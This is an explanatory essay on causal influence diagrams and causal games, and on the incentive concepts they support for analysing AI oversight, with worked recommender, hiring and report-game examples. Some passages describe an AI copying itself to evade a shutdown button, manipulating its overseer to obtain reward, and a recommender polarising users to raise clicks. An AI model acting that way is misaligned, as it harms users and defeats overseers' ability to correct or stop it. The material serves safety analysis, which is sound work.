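# Incentives in causal games and what they mean for AI oversight

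## Influence diagrams, causal games and equilibria

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for facts, choices and payoffs, and its arrows show which of them affect which. Before a system is deployed, AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out what it stands to gain from learning or changing a fact. If it stands to gain, they say it has an incentive. An analyst might try to certify that an AI has no incentive to influence its overseer by checking that no route runs from the AI's action through the overseer's conduct to the AI's payoff, but this is difficult because the overseer makes choices too. How closely she checks depends on how she expects the AI to behave, and the AI's best action depends on how closely she checks. A diagram with two decision-makers describes a game, and a game can have more than one equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour.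 An incentive may exist in one equilibrium and not in another, even though the graph and every number in it are the same.

### Nodes, information links and policies

An influence diagram has chance nodes, decision nodes and utility nodes. A chance node is a variable that no agent sets directly, such as whether a piece of code contains a fault. A decision node is a variable whose value an agent chooses, and a utility node is a real-valued payoff. Chance nodes are usually drawn as circles or ovals, decision nodes as rectangles and utility nodes as diamonds. When there are several agents, colour shows which agent each decision or utility node belongs to. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node's value depends on the variable at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the agent sees the variable at the tail before choosing. If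 there is no link from a variable to a decision, the agent chooses without seeing that variable.

The standard first example with two agents comes from Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*. Alice is deciding whether to build a patio, which would be worth more to her with an ocean view, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's yard blocks the view. She can poison the tree. Bob can't see whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is getting sick. He can pay for a tree doctor, who lowers the chance that the tree dies over the winter. Alice must decide on the patio before winter, knowing whether a doctor came but not how the tree is doing. In the diagram, poisoning the tree and building the patio are Alice's decisions, calling the doctor is Bob's, and the tree's sickness and death are chance nodes. Bob's decision has an information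 link from the tree's sickness but not from the poisoning.

A decision rule gives the probability of each action for each combination of values the agent might see. Bob's rule might be to call the doctor with probability 0.9 if the tree looks sick and never otherwise. An agent's decision rules together make up its policy, and all the agents' policies make up a policy profile (Koller and Milch write "strategy" and "strategy profile"). A decision rule has the same form as a chance node's table of conditional probabilities, so if an analyst fixes Bob's rule, his decision becomes another chance node and Alice faces an ordinary single-agent problem. If the analyst fixes every rule, the diagram becomes a Bayesian network, in which the probability of any course of events is the product, over all nodes, of the probability of each node's value given its parents' values. An agent's expected utility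 is the average of its summed payoffs under those probabilities.

This conversion lets an analyst treat an overseer as part of the AI's environment. This treatment is exact as long as the overseer's rule does not change.

### d-separation

We can sometimes tell from the graph alone, without any numbers, whether learning one variable could give someone information about another. The test is d-separation, which Judea Pearl developed for Bayesian networks. It checks whether the variables someone already knows block every path along which information could pass between two others. Any path longer than a single arrow consists of overlapping triples of nodes, and each triple has one of three shapes.

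In a chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third. For example, an AI's action changes a log entry, which sets off an alert. The alert is evidence about the action, but it gives no further evidence to someone who has read the log. In a fork, two variables share a cause. Hard tasks lead to more errors by the AI and more overtime for the overseer, so errors and overtime are correlated, except among tasks of equal difficulty. In a collider, two independent causes share an effect, and they become dependent once the effect is known. Suppose an alarm sounds if the AI has a fault or if the sensor glitches, and each happens independently with probability 0.1. Before anyone knows whether the alarm has sounded, learning of a glitch doesn't change the probability of a fault. Once the alarm has sounded, the probability of a fault rises to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and learning of a glitch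 brings it back down to 0.1.

A set of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in the set, or a collider for which neither the middle node nor any of its descendants is in the set. The set d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. In the tree example, the sickness d-separates the poisoning from the tree's death, so if Bob can see that the tree is sick, knowing whether it was poisoned would not help him predict its death.

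If a set of variables d-separates two others, the two are independent given that set under every probability distribution compatible with the graph. If it does not, they are dependent given that set under at least one such distribution, but may still be independent under the actual one. Every graphical result about incentives has the same asymmetry.

### Multi-agent influence diagrams and Nash equilibrium

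Koller and Milch define a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) as a set of agents and a directed acyclic graph whose nodes are chance variables and each agent's decision and utility variables. Each chance variable has a probability distribution for every combination of its parents' values. Each utility variable is a fixed function of its parents and has no children. Decision variables come without distributions because the agents supply them. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes the same object as a graph plus parameters for every non-decision node, and requires that any choice of decision rules turn the diagram into a Bayesian network.

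We use Nash equilibria to predict what the agents will do. If πᵢ is agent i's policy, π₋ᵢ is the other agents' policies and EUᵢ is agent i's expected utility, then πᵢ is a best response to π₋ᵢ if EUᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ EUᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every alternative policy π′ᵢ. A Nash equilibrium is a policy profile in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

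Hammond and colleagues work with a version of Michael Spence's job market game, and it shows how little the definition may pin down. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with probability 1/2 each, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system sees the worker's education but not the temperament, and offers a job or refuses. A job is worth 5 to the worker; studying costs 1 to a hard-working worker and 2 to a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, loses 1 by refusing a hard one and gets nothing from refusing a lazy one. (Put an AI that knows whether its work is sound in place of the worker, and an overseer who sees only its report in place of the hiring system, and the information links are the same.)

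Let b be the probability that an applicant with a given education is hard-working. The firm's expected payoff is 3b − 2(1 − b) = 5b − 2 from hiring and −b from refusing, so the system should hire when b exceeds 1/3 and may do either when b equals 1/3. Three kinds of equilibrium follow.

| Equilibrium | Worker's policy | Hiring system's policy | Worker's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies | Never goes to university | Hires non-graduates; hires graduates with any probability q | 5 |
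| Some study | Goes with probability 1/2 if hard-working, never if lazy | Hires graduates; hires non-graduates with probability 4/5 | 4 |
| Everybody studies | Always goes | Hires graduates; hires non-graduates with some probability r of at most 3/5 | 3.5 |

Each line can be confirmed by hand. When nobody studies, b is 1/2 among non-graduates and the system hires them, so a degree would only lower a worker's payoff. When everybody studies, b is 1/2 among graduates. A lazy worker then gets 5 − 2 = 3 by studying and 5r by not studying, and so has no reason to stop studying as long as r is no more than 3/5. When some study, every graduate is hard-working, while non-graduates are hard-working with probability (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3, which leaves the firm indifferent between hiring and rejecting them. If it hires them four times in five, a worker who doesn't study gets 4 on average, the same as a hard-working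 worker gets with a degree.

The game has multiple equilibria for two reasons. First, each policy is best only against the other, and the payoffs do not favour one pair of mutually fitting policies over another. The firm is also indifferent, since its expected utility is 1/2 in all three cases by the same arithmetic, which Hammond and colleagues do not print. Second, the probabilities q and r are free. When nobody studies, the system never observes a graduate, so any rule for graduates gives the firm the same expected utility. An observation that never occurs under the profile in play is called an off-path context. Game theorists have ways of discarding equilibria that rest on unreasonable behaviour in such contexts, but the plain definition of Nash equilibrium admits them all.

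A MAID may also have no equilibrium. Nash's theorem guarantees one in finite games where each agent may draw a complete deterministic policy at random before play begins. If agents instead randomise separately at each decision, as under the decision rules above, Hammond and colleagues show that an equilibrium may not exist, though one always does if no agent forgets what it has done or seen. This condition always holds when the AI and the overseer make only one decision each. For agents that do forget, Fox (2024) considers policies drawn at random before play and two kinds of correlated equilibrium in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*.

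### What causal and structural causal games add

The arrows in a MAID need only represent probabilistic dependence, which is enough to solve the game but doesn't show whether one variable influences another. A causal game is a MAID in which the resulting network is causal whatever policies the agents adopt. An analyst can therefore compute the effect of forcing a variable Y to a value y, written do(Y = y), by deleting the arrows into Y, setting Y to y, and leaving every other variable's conditional distribution unchanged.

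In the job market game, observing a worker at university and forcing a worker to go there give different expected payoffs whenever education carries information about the worker. In the equilibrium where some workers study, a worker observed at university is certainly hard-working and has an expected payoff of 5 − 1 = 4. A worker forced to go is lazy with probability 1/2, so the expected payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

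Because there are several equilibria, a causal question about a game has one answer for each. Hammond and colleagues give the worker's expected utility under forced study as −3/2 or 7/2, but these are better read as the end points of a range. In the equilibria where nobody studies, the system hires graduates with an arbitrary probability q, so a worker forced to study expects 5q − 3/2, which can take any value between the two figures. Forcing the worker to study therefore leaves the worker with a positive payoff in some Nash equilibria but not all. Anyone who certifies a claim about a causal game has to say whether it holds in every equilibrium or in at least one.

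A structural causal game also supports counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened in a case where we know part of what did happen. Each variable is a deterministic function of its parents and one extra random input, called an exogenous variable, which holds all the chance that affects it. To answer a counterfactual question, we update the probabilities of the exogenous variables given what happened, make the hypothetical change, and compute the result. For example, in the equilibrium where some workers study, a worker who did not go to university is hard-working with probability 1/3. With a degree, that worker would have had the job, for an expected utility of 5 − (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2) = 10/3. In the same equilibrium, the expected utility is therefore 4 if we observe that a worker went to university, 3.5 if we force a worker to go, and about 3.33 if we ask what would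 have happened had a worker who stayed away gone instead. Hammond and colleagues give 7/2 as the only answer to this last question, but with their payoffs that value arises only if nobody studies and the system would have hired any graduate.

Answering counterfactual questions requires more knowledge than predicting the effects of interventions. If an agent randomises, infinitely many deterministic functions reproduce its probabilities, and the answer to a counterfactual can depend on which function is correct. Hammond and colleagues assume that an agent's random draws are independent across the things it might see and across the rules it might follow. The answer can also depend on which equilibrium the agents would play in the imagined world. For most purposes, Hammond and colleagues use the simplest convention, which is to solve the changed game afresh and ignore which equilibrium the agents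 actually played. They also describe an alternative that keeps every decision rule the change could not have affected.

### Mechanised graphs

The diagrams so far don't show how policies depend on one another. The hiring system's rule and the worker's rule each suit the other, yet the only arrow between their decisions is the information link from education to hiring. A mechanised graph shows this dependence. Every node in the original game gets one new parent, its mechanism. A decision node's mechanism holds the decision rule, and any other node's mechanism holds its parameters, which are probabilities or a payoff function. Further arrows between mechanisms, always into a decision rule, show what an agent must consider when choosing that rule.

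In the job market example, the worker's rule has incoming arrows from the probability of being hard-working, the worker's own payoffs and the hiring system's rule. The hiring system's rule has incoming arrows from the probability of being hard-working, the firm's payoffs and the worker's rule. Neither side needs to know the other's payoffs once it knows the other's rule. The original graph has no cycles, by definition, but this one has a cycle between the two rules because each has to suit the other. Graphical tests related to d-separation determine which of these arrows are necessary, which directly affects what can be established about a game from its diagram.

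An agent may have several equally good decision rules, so an arrow between mechanisms does not determine a single one. Hammond and colleagues therefore give each decision rule a rationality relation, which specifies the acceptable rules given the mechanisms with arrows into it. If the acceptable rules are the best responses and each agent makes one decision, the rule profiles that satisfy all the relations are the Nash equilibria. The framework also allows other relations. For example, an analyst who doubts that an overseer optimises perfectly can accept every rule that comes within some margin of the best.

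The mechanised graph also separates two ways of changing a game that need no distinction in a single-agent diagram. A post-policy intervention changes an ordinary node after the agents have settled their rules, which stay fixed. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism, and the other agents learn of it and adapt. Hammond and colleagues illustrate the pre-policy case with a lottery that sends workers to university on a fair coin toss, whatever their temperament. If the hiring system's designers know of the lottery, a degree is no evidence of temperament, b is 1/2 for everyone, the system hires everyone, and the worker expects 5 − 0.75 = 4.25. Suppose instead that the lottery is post-policy, run in secret from the equilibrium in which everybody studies. The system still hires every graduate but hires non-graduates only with probability r, which is at most 3/5, so the worker expects (3.5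 + 5r)/2, which lies between 1.75 and 3.25. The two cases differ only in whether the hiring system can adapt to the lottery, and that adaptation raises the worker's expected utility by at least 1.

Many real changes are visible to some parties and hidden from others. An overseer may, for instance, install a new monitor and tell the auditors but not the AI. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the formalism to such cases. They prove that any causal intervention breaks down into four basic operations: fixing an ordinary variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. They let each agent respond only to the changes it can see. For example, they use this to model commitment, in which an agent gains an advantage by binding itself to a policy before the others choose. *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction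 via Structural Causal Games* (2024) applies the pre-policy case to people and AI systems, with some agents setting their policies in advance and the others observing those policies before choosing their own.

### Origins of the formalism and recent work

Influence diagrams began as a tool for a single decision-maker. Miller and colleagues described them in 1976, and Ronald Howard and James Matheson gave the account that later writers usually cite. According to Koller and Milch, Ross Shachter had recognised by 1986 that the diagrams could extend to several agents, but hardly anyone pursued the idea for some time. Koller and Milch took it up for computational reasons. A game tree branches at every decision and every observed chance event, so its size grows exponentially with their number, while a diagram of the same game may grow only linearly. In one example, landowners along a new road decide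 in turn what to build. With four plots, the tree has 6,561 end points. Koller and Milch solved the game for 34 plots in under an hour and a half by splitting the diagram into small games and solving them in order. The journal version of their paper appeared in 2003.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, extended MAIDs with subgames, which are parts of a game that can be solved separately. This let them apply some of the standard ways of ruling out implausible equilibria. Their 2023 paper then added causality by combining MAIDs with Pearl's account of interventions and counterfactuals. Philip Dawid used an earlier form of the mechanism nodes in 2002 but did not examine how the mechanisms depend on one another.

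Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended these definitions or developed related models, but has not replaced them. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) takes MAIDs as the foundation of causal games and adds a "causal Bayesian game" for players who are unsure of the causal structure. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) uses a structural causal model to derive a different kind of game, in which the system moves from state to state as agents intervene on their own variables. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) draws on structural causal games to model a single agent's recurring decisions under limits on memory and attention, and leaves multiple agents to future work.

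The most important extension for oversight concerns what the agents believe. The 2023 definitions assume that every agent knows the parameters of the game, and Hammond and colleagues acknowledge this assumption but do not relax it. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) drops it, so agents can hold different and even inconsistent beliefs about the game and about one another's beliefs. In its example, an AI agent is wrong about both the game it is playing with a human and what the human believes. An ordinary equilibrium does not predict how such an AI will behave, because its policy is a best response to the overseer it wrongly believes it faces.

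## The incentive concepts for a single decision-maker

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines four incentives for a single decision-maker, such as the agent that remains once an analyst has fixed every other rule in a game. Two of these are much older concepts: value of information, introduced by Ronald Howard in 1966, and value of control, introduced by Ross Shachter in 1986. Because these apply even to things an agent cannot see or change, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) added response incentives and an early version of instrumental control incentives.

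A small recommender system can illustrate all four concepts. The numbers are invented, because the examples in *Agent Incentives* are qualitative. A user prefers either sport or politics, with probability 1/2 each. The recommender sees a profile that records this preference correctly 80% of the time, then shows either a sports post or a politics post. The user clicks with probability 0.6 if the post matches the preference and 0.2 if it doesn't, and each click gives the recommender a utility of 1. In the diagram, the preference has arrows to the profile and to the click, the profile has an information link to the recommender's decision, and the decision has an arrow to the click. The best policy is to follow the profile, which gives an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52.

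### Value of information and response incentives

Value of information measures how much an agent would gain by seeing a variable X before making its decision D. If EU(π) is the agent's expected utility under policy π, then X has value of information when

max EU(π) without the link X → D < max EU(π) with the link X → D.

The value is the difference between the two sides. The agent picks its best policy separately in each case, so the comparison assumes that it adapts to what it can see. The decision must not affect X, because a link from X back to the decision would then create a cycle.

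Without the profile, the recommender can only guess, and its expected utility is 0.4, so the profile is worth 0.52 − 0.4 = 0.12. If the recommender could also see the preference, its expected utility would rise from 0.52 to 0.6, so the preference has a value of information of 0.08 even though the recommender can't see it.

A response incentive concerns what the decision depends on. Let ε stand for the values of all the exogenous variables. D(ε) is the decision the agent makes in those circumstances, and D_x(ε) is the decision it makes in the same circumstances if someone forces X to the value x. A policy responds to X if

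D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some x and some ε,

and X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to X. This is a post-policy intervention, so the agent can react only through what it observes. In the recommender, both the profile and the preference have response incentives. The recommender never sees the preference, but a different preference would usually have produced a different profile and so a different post.

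Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference between a response incentive and value of information with a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. In their hypothetical cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and later grade. Gender affects neither education nor grade. The model's inputs are gender and school. There is a response incentive on race, because an applicant of a different race might have attended a different school and received a different prediction. But race has no value of information, because adding it would not improve a prediction that already uses the school. If the university removes the school from the inputs, race can no longer affect the prediction, so the response incentive disappears. Race then has value of information, because it would help predict the grade.

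The response incentive is the concept to check for fairness. Everitt and colleagues prove that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing the attribute would change some decisions. Value of information is more of an early warning, because if knowing race would help the model, the unfairness can return when the model later gains access to something that correlates with race.

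Even a variable that the agent sees and needs may have no response incentive. Suppose a cook knows the weight of a bowl and reads the combined weight of bowl and flour from a scale. The bowl's weight has value of information, because without it the cook can't work out how much flour there is. But if someone swaps in a heavier bowl and tells the cook its weight, the reading goes up by the extra weight and the cook still adds the same amount of flour. An optimal policy that subtracts the bowl's weight from the reading therefore never responds to the bowl's weight.

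A response incentive exists only if every optimal policy responds to the variable, so its absence guarantees only that some optimal policy ignores the variable. Training might produce a different one. For example, if the profile were right only half the time, it would be useless, and the recommender could follow it or ignore it without performing any worse. When a response incentive is present, every optimal policy responds, but not necessarily in the way the designers want. Everitt and colleagues note that it may be desirable for an AI to have a response incentive on its shutdown button, but an AI could respond to the button by copying itself elsewhere instead of shutting down.

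### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

Value of control measures how much an agent would gain if it could also choose how X is set. Let g be a replacement for the function that determines X, with the same inputs, and let EU(π, g) be the agent's expected utility when it follows π and g determines X. Then X has positive value of control if

max EU(π) over policies π < max EU(π, g) over policies π and replacements g.

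If the recommender could make every user prefer sport, it would show only sports posts and get 0.6 clicks per post. The preference's value of control is therefore 0.6 − 0.52 = 0.08. The profile has the same value of control, because the recommender could use a replacement function that always records the preference correctly.

The recommender can't do either of these things, as its only choice is which post to show. Carey and colleagues give the example of a chess program, which would gain from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately even if it had no way to do so. They raise the same objection to value of information, since a pilot would gain from knowing the plane's altitude even if the altimeter were broken beyond repair.

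An instrumental control incentive is present only if the agent's own decision affects its utility through X. Suppose the agent observes o and makes the decision that its policy prescribes. Let X_d be the value X would have had if the decision had been d. Let U(X_d) be the utility that results if X takes that value while the actual decision keeps all its other effects. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, given the observation o, if for every optimal policy π

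E_π[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E_π[U | o]

for some alternative decision d. The 2021 formula leaves "for some d" implicit, while the 2020 version states it. The earlier version is also slightly easier to satisfy, because the observation that reveals the effect can differ from one optimal policy to another.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the formula in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. The first copy affects the world only through X, and the second affects it in every other way. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if the first copy affects its utility. In the recommender, the post does not affect the preference, so the first copy has no effect and there is no incentive.

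Value of information and value of control compare the best results an agent could get under two sets of conditions. Response incentives and instrumental control incentives concern the agent's behaviour under the actual conditions. Because this behaviour may differ between optimal policies, the definitions require the property to hold for every optimal policy.

### The graphical criteria

Each definition applies to a model with numbers, but an analyst often has only a graph. Everitt and colleagues say that a graph admits an incentive if at least one model with that graph has that incentive. For each of the four concepts, they prove that a graph admits the incentive exactly when it contains a certain kind of path.

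Three of the four criteria depend on which observations are requisite. An observation X is non-requisite if the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate X from every utility node that the decision can affect. In the grade example, gender is non-requisite and the high school is requisite. Deleting the information links from all non-requisite observations gives the minimal reduction of the graph. There is always an optimal policy that uses only the remaining links. We can construct one by taking any optimal policy and making it act as though the non-requisite observations always had one fixed combination of values that can actually occur. Its expected utility doesn't change, because those observations carry no further information about any utility the decision can affect.

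| Concept | What the graph must contain | The user's preference in the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | X is a requisite observation once we add the link X → D | 0.08 |
| Response incentive | A directed path from X to D in the minimal reduction | Present |
| Value of control | A directed path from X to a utility node in the minimal reduction | 0.08 |
| Instrumental control incentive | A directed path from D to a utility node that passes through X | Absent |

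Suppose we change the example so that the recommender sees the user's preference as well as the profile. The profile then adds no information about the click, so the link from the profile to the decision is non-requisite and the reduction deletes it. This leaves no directed path from the profile to the click, and the recommender would gain nothing by making the profile more accurate. Without the reduction, we would wrongly conclude that it could gain, because the original graph has a path from the profile through the decision to the click. The criterion for instrumental control incentives doesn't need the reduction, because a path that starts at the decision can't pass through one of the decision's own information links without forming a cycle.

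All four criteria are sound: if the required path is missing, no choice of probabilities and payoffs produces the incentive. They are also complete: if the path is there, some choice produces it. An analyst can therefore use the graph alone to rule out an incentive, but needs the probabilities and payoffs to confirm one. For example, the cook's diagram allows a response incentive on the bowl's weight because its information link is requisite, but there is no such incentive under the arithmetic of an ordinary scale.

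Completeness for value of information doesn't follow from the completeness of d-separation, because even when X and the utility are dependent, X can affect only the spread of the payoffs and leave the best action unchanged. Everitt and colleagues say that Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen's 1999 attempt at a proof missed this. The proof by Everitt and colleagues constructs a model in which the agent needs the observation. In the simplest case, X carries the result of a coin flip and the agent gets a utility of 1 for naming that result. Its expected utility is 1 if it observes X, but otherwise it can only guess.

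If the path contains colliders, the construction makes the agent combine several observations to find the answer. For example, let X and S be independent random bits, and let the agent see X and a third bit that shows whether X and S are equal. The agent must name S, which it can work out from the two observations together but not from either alone. With ordinary bits, forcing X to a new value would also change the comparison bit, so the agent would still name S and its decision would not change. For response incentives, Everitt and colleagues therefore let the variables take a third value, 0, and consider an intervention that sets X to 0, which erases the signal.

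### The content-recommendation example

Everitt and colleagues apply the criteria to a system that chooses a series of posts to maximise clicks. Its designers want it to match posts to each user's interests, not to show polarising posts that make the user's clicks easier to predict. The system sees a model of the user's original opinions. The posts and the original opinions both affect the user's later opinions, which the researchers call "influenced user opinions". The clicks depend on the posts and these influenced opinions.

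The problem comes from the path posts → influenced opinions → clicks, which runs from the system's decision through the user's opinions to the system's utility. The graph therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions. The original opinions and the model of them both admit value of control, but neither admits an instrumental control incentive, because the posts can't affect either one.

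A numerical example illustrates the incentive. Suppose users start out calm, and the system shows them either a neutral feed, which leaves them calm, or a polarising feed, which agitates them. The table gives the probability that a user clicks on a post.

| Feed | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Polarising | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The best policy is to show the polarising feed, which gets 0.6 clicks per post against 0.3 for the neutral feed. To test for an instrumental control incentive, we keep the polarising feed but give the user the opinions that the neutral feed would have produced. The click rate falls to 0.2, so the incentive is present. Because 0.2 is also below the neutral feed's 0.3, the polarising feed is the better choice only because of how it changes the user's opinions.

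The influenced opinions have no value of control in this model, because the system can already agitate its users and no combination of feed and opinions gets more than 0.6. An instrumental control incentive can therefore exist without value of control. This is hard to see from the graphical criteria alone, because every graph that admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable also admits value of control for it. The reverse is also possible, since the first recommender had value of control over the user's preference but no instrumental control incentive.

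An instrumental control incentive also doesn't show which way changing the variable would help the system. Suppose calm users click on polarising posts with probability 0.8 instead of 0.2. The polarising feed is still the best choice, with a click rate of 0.6, because it always agitates the user. If it had the neutral feed's effect on opinions, its click rate would be 0.8. The incentive is still present because the two rates differ, even though the system would now do better if its users stayed calm.

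The redesign rewards the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, rather than for actual clicks. This removes the arrow from influenced opinions to the utility, and with it the path that created the incentive to influence them. The system still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it continues to look for posts that suit the user. With the first set of numbers, the model predicts 0.3 clicks for a neutral post and 0.2 for a polarising one, because it makes its predictions for a calm user. The system therefore switches to the neutral feed, and the real click rate falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

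This works only if the predictions are about the original user. If the designers train the model on the clicks of people whom earlier posts already agitated, it will predict 0.6 for polarising posts and the system will go back to showing them. The graph would still have no path through the user's opinions, so there would still be no instrumental control incentive on them, but users would become agitated as a side effect that the concept doesn't cover. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it individually.

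### Several decisions by one agent

The four definitions and their criteria cover one agent that makes one decision, such as a classifier that labels one input at a time. An analyst can also treat an agent's whole policy as a single choice made at the start, but it is then unclear which of the agent's later decisions an incentive belongs to. The criteria don't measure how strong an incentive is. They also require the analyst to know which way the causal arrows point, and data on the variables may not reveal this. Everitt and colleagues show that two diagrams can give the same probabilities under every policy but imply different incentives.

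van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, extended one of the four criteria to agents that make several decisions. A diagram is soluble if we can order the decisions so that the agent can choose an optimal rule for each without knowing which rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done always satisfies this condition, and some forgetful agents do too. The analyst deletes non-requisite links one at a time, because one deletion can make another link non-requisite. The order of deletion doesn't affect the final graph. Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen had proved in 2000 that a link deleted in this way never has value. van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse for chance variables: if the link survives, the observation has positive value of information in some model.

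The converse is harder to prove with several decisions, because a later decision can make up for information an earlier one lacked. If an agent sees the same coin flip before each of two decisions but only has to name the result at the end, it doesn't need to see the coin the first time. The proof therefore gives the later decision a second task that depends on the earlier one. Its simplest version works like a game with two boxes, each containing a random bit. A coin flip selects one of the boxes, and the agent chooses a box to open. It then sees the coin and the bit in the open box, and must name a box and say which bit it contains. It scores one point if the bit is right and another if it named the selected box.

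If the agent sees the coin before it opens a box, it can open the selected box and score 2. Otherwise, it opens the wrong box half the time. When it does, its best option is to name the selected box and guess the bit, which scores 1.5 on average. Its overall expected score without seeing the coin first is therefore 1.75, so seeing it first raises the expected score by 0.25.

The theorem doesn't cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions. An agent that makes a choice and later needs to match it can decide in advance what that choice will be, so the link from the earlier choice to the later one is requisite but has no value in any model. Van Merwijk and colleagues left the other three concepts, and diagrams with several agents, to future work.

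*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) studies diagrams that are not soluble. In its simplest example, an agent sees a coin flip and makes a mark, then later has to name the result after seeing only the mark. The best way to read the mark depends on the rule the agent used to make it, so the diagram isn't soluble. Seeing the mark raises the agent's expected utility from 0.5 to 1, so remembering a past decision can have value when that decision carries information. None of the existing criteria could settle this case. In 2020, Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim proposed a more powerful test for ruling out the value of an observation. The 2024 paper proves that one of the test's conditions is necessary for a wide class of graphs, but leaves open whether the whole test is complete.

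### The human as a chance node

In all of these applications, the people in the diagram are chance nodes. The recommender's user clicks with a fixed probability for each combination of posts and opinions, and has no payoffs or policy. Van Merwijk and colleagues also treat the person as a chance node when they analyse a robot that takes orders from her. The robot doesn't know her preferences, which determine its reward, but her orders depend on them. They assume that she has already settled her policy, and by their criterion her orders can then have value of information for the robot. If she gave different orders once she knew how the robot would use them, the orders would carry different information about her preferences.

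The same issue arises with overseers. Everitt and colleagues discuss Stuart Russell's concern that an advanced AI might manipulate its human overseer to obtain reward. They interpret this as an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour. To apply their criterion, an analyst has to represent that behaviour as a node in the diagram that responds to the AI's action according to a fixed rule.

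In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always appropriate to hold everyone else's policies fixed. Their definitions of value of information, value of control and instrumental control incentives all involve a hypothetical change to what the agent can see or influence, and others might respond to that change. For example, an adversary who knows that an agent has gained information might act more cautiously. Response incentives don't raise this problem, because the intervention comes after everyone has settled on a policy. For the other three concepts, the single-decision criteria apply if nobody else adapts, but an overseer who learns that the AI can now see her inspection schedule has good reason to change it.

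## What it means to have an incentive at an equilibrium

To apply the single-agent definitions in a game, an analyst has to decide whether the other agents adapt to an imagined change, such as hiding a fact from the AI, and which equilibrium the claim is about. Hammond and colleagues suggest asking whether an agent has a given incentive in any of the game's rational outcomes, but they leave the definitions to future work. The definitions below are one direct way to supply them. They are built from published concepts, but the incentive values are derived here, in steps short enough to check by hand.

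### Holding the other policies fixed

For the fixed-policy reading, we take an equilibrium π and fix the policy of every agent except agent i. The other agents' decisions become chance nodes and we ignore their utilities, which leaves a diagram with a single decision-maker. Agent i has an incentive at π if it has that incentive in this diagram under the single-agent definition. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar step for one agent with several decisions, in which an analyst can assign policies to the later decisions and study the first one alone.

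This definition does not use agent i's own equilibrium policy, πᵢ. For example, a response incentive requires every optimal policy to respond to the variable, and the optimal policies are all of agent i's best responses to π₋ᵢ, of which πᵢ is only one. If two equilibria differ only in agent i's policy, agent i therefore has the same incentives at both. The definition uses the other agents' full policies, including what they would do in off-path contexts.

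Hammond and colleagues give one example that comes close to this reading. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on, so the robot has to learn her preferences from her actions. In the example, the human has made two moves and the robot one, so only the robot's second decision remains. Hammond and colleagues conclude that the robot has a response incentive on the human's preferences, because a path in the diagram runs from those preferences through her latest action to the robot's decision. The robot also has an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the world, because another path runs from its decision through that state to the reward.

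The paths show only that these incentives are possible in the graph. Whether the response incentive is present depends on the human's policy. If she would act the same way whatever she wanted, the robot learns nothing about her preferences from her actions and loses nothing by ignoring her actions. Whether she benefits from signaling her preferences depends on what she expects the robot to infer from the signal.

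### The report game

The smallest oversight game with this feature has one AI, one overseer and one task, which is unsafe with probability 0.3. The AI sees whether the task is unsafe and reports either "ok" or "warn". The overseer sees only the report, then approves or blocks the task. Both get a payoff of 1 if she blocks an unsafe task or approves a safe one, and 0 otherwise, so they have no conflict of interest.

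To find the equilibria, let x be the probability that the overseer blocks after "warn" and y the probability that she blocks after "ok". When the task is unsafe, the AI prefers whichever report is more likely to get the task blocked, and when the task is safe, it prefers the other report. This gives three cases.

- If x is greater than y, the AI warns exactly when the task is unsafe. The overseer's best rule is then to block after every warning and approve everything else. This is the truthful equilibrium, and both get 1.
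- If x is less than y, the result is the same with the two words swapped.
- If x equals y, the report makes no difference, and every policy is equally good for the AI. The overseer blocks with the same probability after either report. Since only 30% of tasks are unsafe overall, at least one of the reports must leave the task more likely safe than not, so that probability has to be zero. She always approves, and both get 0.7.

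The table shows the AI's incentives at the truthful equilibrium and at an equilibrium where the overseer always approves, using the fixed-policy reading.

| The AI's incentive | Truthful equilibrium | Overseer always approves |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information about safety | 0.3 | 0 |
| Response incentive on safety | Yes | No |
| Instrumental control incentive on the overseer's decision | Yes | No |
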